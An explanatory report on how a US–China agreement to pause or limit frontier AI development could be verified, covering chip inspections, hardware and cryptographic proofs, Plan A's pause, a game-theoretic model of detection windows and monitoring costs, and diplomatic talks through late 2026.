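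At that rate, proving every step of a 90-day training run would keep the same chips busy for nearly 250 years. Full training would be harder to prove than light fine-tuning. Proving one randomly chosen step in a thousand would take about as much computing as the run itself. Proofs about a finished model's answers are much closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list a company that reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single chip. Such a proof could show that a company was serving the model that had passed the tests, but not how it had trained that model.

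Baker and colleagues expect states will probably be able to bypass the technical layers until researchers solve the problems listed in the paper. Until then, an agreement would have to rely mainly on people and intelligence agencies. Philanthropic funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one of the main hardware proposals, while replacing the chips might cost $120 billion.

### Inspectors instead of new technology

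Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They propose installing specialised verification hardware in data centres and building one data centre that both sides have checked, where tests could run without exposing secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, doubts that companies would achieve the necessary security by themselves.

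In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about the near term. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They agree that most technical methods need years of research but argue that physical access can often substitute for these methods. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work, inspectors could almost immediately start counting chips, checking them for tampering and setting up cameras.

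The disagreement is partly about what inspectors have to verify. Counting chips requires no new technology, and cameras can help confirm that the chips stay where they are. Inspectors can also limit what the chips can do. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with any others. Inspectors could enforce this by controlling the connections, without reading any code.

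But visitors who walk through a data centre cannot tell what its computers are calculating. They need either the new hardware or access to the code. Scher and Thiergart themselves call it difficult to verify that known chips are not training a large model. Access to the code would replace the missing technology, but it would expose the secrets that the technology is supposed to protect.

The two reports also make different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty has to cover anyway. They also assume that developers will learn to train models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, which would weaken any limit on connections. The history of inspections supports Harack and colleagues' view of access. Even under Gorbachev,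 the Soviet Union kept American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk. Physical inspection could therefore support a simple rule fairly soon, such as a limit on how many chips a site may have or how it may connect them. But a treaty that allowed some training runs and forbade others would need much of the technology that Harack and colleagues want states to build.

### Separating compliance from secrets

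New technology might ease the transparency–security trade-off that kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces, because sensors can replace people and send home only what the treaty requires. But Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the AI tools that help an inspecting state recognise a secret training run can also extract unrelated secrets from the same data.

His examples involve information that sounds harmless. Even summary reports on how a laboratory uses its chips, collected over months, may show how often it starts new experiments. Records of failures and repairs may show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, this information could help a rival estimate when the next model will appear or how fast the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The inspecting state can also store the data and analyse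 them again in five years with better tools, so the inspected state has to consider what a rival might later infer from them, as well as what it can infer now.

Daley argues that this produces a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it supplies. The other side becomes less certain that the first state is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Better analysis, which makes cheating easier to detect, can therefore also hinder agreement.

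As a remedy he proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should physically and institutionally separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see would not be enough, because Iraq received such assurances while the CIA was using the inspection teams.

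The loop is plausible but need not continue indefinitely. American negotiators broke a similar one before the INF Treaty by dropping their demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The treaty's neutron detectors were filterable in Daley's sense because they gave only a crude count. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway follows the same principle, since the inspected state sees a copy of everything its rival receives. An inspector who gets one "pass" or "fail" for a 90-day run also has much less to analyse than one who gets hourly readings from 30,000 chips.

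Ambiguous findings are harder to reconcile with filterability. A "fail" has to lead to questions, and the answers will be more detailed than the original result, as they were when a warhead failed to match its template. Daley acknowledges that filterability also cannot restrain the inspecting state's spies and satellites, and that nobody has yet shown whether such a system could withstand a state's efforts to defeat it. He recommends that the two sides test how much each device detects and how much it leaks before their negotiating positions harden. Testing both makes sense because an engineer who measures only detection will tend to recommend collecting more data.

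### Chips that a rival designed

China has particular reason to distrust verification built into chips, since American companies design many of the most advanced ones. In 2025 members of the US Congress proposed that exported AI chips should be able to report their location, as a check on smuggling. China's government saw this type of feature as a possible means of surveillance or sabotage. That July, its internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

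Some proposals would increase that fear. If chips stopped working without regular permission, hidden stocks would be useless, but whoever issued the permission could shut down the AI industry of a state that relied on those chips. Baker and colleagues mention a milder version, in which the inspected state issues the permissions and the inspecting state only observes how many it issues. That would still reveal a hidden stock without letting a rival turn off any chips.

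Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, explain why publishing a design might not reassure a rival. A subtle weakness can survive inspection, and people have long suspected that the US National Security Agency planted some in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the security parts together from scratch and justify every choice to each other. Rivals that trusted each other too little for that could each build a guard processor to the same specification and attach both to every AI chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. In their illustration, this raises the cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which seems affordable. But either state could then disable chips by making its own processor produce wrong outputs, so this arrangement protects better against false reports than against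 sabotage.

The distrust of American controls does not extend to verification itself. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong calls for records that reveal tampering and cryptographic proof of what a model did, so that outsiders need not take a developer's word for it. Dong is writing about trust in developers. Letting a rival state check them is a larger demand, but the same tools could serve both purposes.

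On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation and examine how to turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. They divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, which they treat as complementary. They also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust, which bears on the problem of backdoors. They acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on how to frame the problem, but it does not commit either government to anything.

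The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed much more modest measures. In September they agreed to keep talking about AI safety and considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Neither government reliably has the information about its own AI companies that it would need for even this system, or for accurate declarations about them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, several agencies share supervision of AI, and no central body specialises in its safety.

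## A verified US–China pause in AI development: whether detection comes in time

Even reliable monitoring of AI chips is of little use if it detects cheating only after the cheater has benefited. Plan A, a detailed proposal for a pause, depends on the United States and China each being able to react before then. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published it in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

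### The pause in Plan A

In the plan's scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. AI advances under a ceiling that they raise together, reaching the level of top human experts in 2035. They then pause for about five years to work on safety. Each state declares its computing power, and the other's inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research public.

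Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two states would find the chips. New chips are easy to track because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so auditors could watch the factories. To find existing chips, investigators would look for very large data centres and follow the manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of them. Each state would then move those chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect.

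The plan assumes that a cheating state hides the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips. A country with ten million chips would hide 150,000, enough for a large secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the legal projects would have far more computing power. But the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

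A state could also try to train a model by linking many ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

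*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent on the price of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to be ready after one or two years of work, while Harack and colleagues estimated about five. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

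### How long a rival needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Gan tested whether a pause like Plan A's could hold. In his model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes development. Its catch-up time is the number of months it needs to reach the leader's frozen level.

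The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. If these are twelve months and two months, inspectors have ten months to find the cheating. Gan counts this window from the start of the violation, whereas arms control experts usually count it from detection.

The catch-up time is longer than six months because the follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer. If both sources of progress stay constant, the catch-up time is

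T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's own research per month and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. Suppose the gap is 100 points, a is 3.4 and δ is 0.133. At first the follower gains about 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. With 50 points left it gains only 10 a month, and near the end little more than 3.4. It needs about twelve months in all.

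In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI models improve and chips accumulate. With the numbers he chose, the follower again needs twelve months at the start of the pause, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying.

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, for example to serve customers. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of that stock. After two years, the follower has 16 times as many chips and can do its own research four times as fast. The gap in capability has not changed, but a secret programme launched then would close it in 5.74 months instead of twelve. The time falls by only about half, not three quarters, because more chips don't help the follower copy faster.

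### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

To find out how much monitoring the two states need, Gan gives each possible outcome a value. He sets survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and assumes that the states would share control equally unless one of them cheated successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A pause that both states keep is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each of them. The same method gives:

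| Outcome | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not react in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other state resumes development and both end up racing. A state therefore gains 0.7 (G) if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 (L) if it fails. By the deterrence formula G/(G + L), the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, to deter cheating.

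Suppose that, while a state is cheating, inspectors make findings at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent, mw must be at least 0.383, so the required rate is

m ≥ 0.383/w.

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. With a twelve-month window, m must be about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation.

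States also have to be willing to pay for this. The gain from cooperation is the value of a mutual pause minus the value of a race, or 1.5. Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each state at 27 times m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

As the window shrinks, monitoring uses up more of the gain:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each state |
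|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the 1.5 that each state gains from the pause, so both would rather race. (This assumes that the leader can restart at once.)

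If the states monitor just enough to deter secret advances, 68 per cent of any attempted anyway would escape timely detection. To catch 90 per cent in time, Harold Brown's minimum for "high confidence", the states would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. The burden on each state would be about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. A government that believes a single successful breakout would be irreversible may find a 32 per cent chance of timely detection hard to accept, even if its rival has no reason to cheat.

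### How to make the agreement last longer

Gan varied his assumptions to see which ones affect the date most:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
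| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

The model's results for a 36-month pause stop at 31.8 months, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. Plan A's pause is meant to last about 60 months, far beyond any date in the table.

Matched safety research makes a mutual pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying that reduction to the example lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each state is then less tempted to cheat and can afford more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer than in the baseline if this raised monitoring costs by less than 27 per cent.

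A follower with as much compute as the leader is harder to deter, because it does its own research and does not slow down as it approaches the leader. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. An agreement could begin at half the baseline cost, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

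If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. Monitoring can then deter cheating only if a small lead is useless. If a cheater needed the equivalent of twelve months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation would hold until month 12.4.

### How much the model can tell us

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls his results conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the security risks of transparency, which might make either government refuse access even if it could easily supply those resources.

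The model also counts the leader as having lost once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. A cheater would therefore have to exploit its temporary lead, for example with a cyberattack or a military threat.

Plan A's decade and Gan's twelve months measure different things. The AI Futures Project estimates how long a project with a small hidden stock of chips would need to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's cheater only has to reach a frozen frontier, and it secretly runs its whole normal programme, which grows with the country's total stock of chips. Under Plan A, most of those chips would be in audited data centres. If a state hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, inspectors kept it from hiding any new ones, and its total stock doubled every six months,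 the hidden share would fall to about 0.1 per cent in two years.

A state could instead expel the auditors and use its declared chips, but its rival would know at once and, even at month 24, would have 5.74 months to respond. Gan's timeline is therefore most worrying if a state can fool the monitors inside its declared data centres. Baker and colleagues think this is probably possible with today's monitoring methods. Until better methods exist, slowing the growth in chips during the pause might do more for the agreement than searching for the last hidden chips.

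### Research that needs few chips

As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so a hidden stock that was once too small can become large enough. Astral Codex Ten concedes that no verified agreement would work once a dangerous model can be trained on a university laboratory's hardware, because anyone could be hiding that much.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could verify compliance with a ban on research that advances AI. He cites an analysis which found that about half of the methods used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

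However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers who want to advance the frontier must eventually test them at scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter says that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both figures could be right, because half of the methods might account for only a small part of the improvement. It is still unclear how much a secret team could achieve with eight chips.

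Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. He lists 28 ways to monitor them, their employers and their computers, or to keep dangerous methods from spreading. Baker and colleagues suggest using rewards and interviews to find secret projects. Governments could also run sting operations and offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. An international judge could approve searches of buildings, files and computers. Inspectors could also be allowed to visit sites at short notice, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though no state has yet used that provision.

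Organisations that admit to working in related fields would face closer supervision. Inspectors might work there full time, as they do at American nuclear power plants. AI tools could scan all the code and report only suspected violations, if both states trusted them. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication and accept monitoring software on their work devices. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

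Much of this would seriously intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a screening method detects 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent. It would flag about 1,015 people, of whom 16 would be guilty. If each flag led to a search or a hostile interview, the system would treat nearly a thousand innocent scientists as suspects. Scher suggests that even unreliable lie detectors could prompt further investigation, but this would spread such errors.

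The harm to science would depend on what the ban covered, which Scher leaves open. A narrow ban might affect a few companies, but a vague one would also discourage work in neighbouring fields, since researchers could not be sure what was legal. Reviews before publication would also delay permitted work. Scher thinks the burden on people might fall if AI systems take over most AI research, because inspectors could watch those systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections. But monitoring would also become harder, because a small model is easy to copy and hide.

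Plan A would make research public instead of restricting what researchers may tell each other. Outsiders could then judge which methods are dangerous, and a company would find it harder to hide a breakthrough. But researchers on a secret project could read the same papers. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the follower copies would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If openness made copying faster, it would shorten that time.

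One critic in the *AI 2040* discussion therefore wanted security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese officials working inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones. A reply defending the plan objected that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if someone discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Restricting publication might delay that discovery and keep it from other groups, but it would not help the two governments verify each other's restraint afterwards.

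### Is a pause in both states' interest?

An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that racing for AI supremacy is misguided, and more dangerous the larger the prize. The winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser could face annihilation if war broke out. A state that sees itself losing would therefore have a reason to sabotage its rival or attack before the race ends, as *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* warns. The winner might also lose control of what it had built.

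The American government draws the opposite conclusion from how much the winner stands to gain. President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, said in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead because its own laboratories were the best defence against attacks using Chinese models.

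The results of Gan's model depend heavily on these beliefs. By his formulas, if strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4, cooperation requires a 50 per cent chance of timely detection instead of 32 per cent, and holds only until about month 11. If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is 50 per cent instead of 40 per cent, cooperation holds until about month 28.

Fear of a race helps sustain the agreement only up to a point, because the agreement also depends on the threat to restart. If a race carries more than about a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe in this example, a state that catches its rival cheating does better by waiting than by racing. The rival can foresee this and cheat. In Gan's own simulation of a race, the risk is 80 per cent. At that risk, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1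 and 10.4. Iklé's question of what follows detection is hardest to answer if racing is as dangerous as many supporters of a pause believe, so they would need a penalty other than joining the race.

China's interest in an agreement is also disputed. Plan A argues that Beijing shares some of Washington's fears and, because it is behind, would benefit from enforced parity. But an agreement can preserve an American lead. In Gan's model, if the leader expects 60 per cent of control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and cooperation ends at month 2.9.

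Chinese officials have so far rejected a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times claimed that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

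The charge has some basis. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, counts it as an advantage that an American slowdown would slow China too. Gan's model also gives the United States a reason to hold China back, since a weaker follower needs longer to catch up and is cheaper to monitor. Beijing would more likely want equal computing power, which in the model rules out an agreement at the baseline cost. A limit that applied equally to both countries would still differ from export controls, and China could test whether the offer was serious by asking to inspect American data centres first.

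The disagreement continued at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, where Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back. Beijing still pays attention to the danger. According to Mint, China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework, which stresses the need to watch whether AI could escape human control.

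### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set it up as a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next round is due in November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments.

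On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

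Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation. But three days before the meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

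None of these announcements commits either country to declare its chips, limit training or admit inspectors. An incident channel could still be useful practice. If one government reported an accident that its rival had already detected, the rival could compare the report with its own information and learn something about how honest such reports are. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
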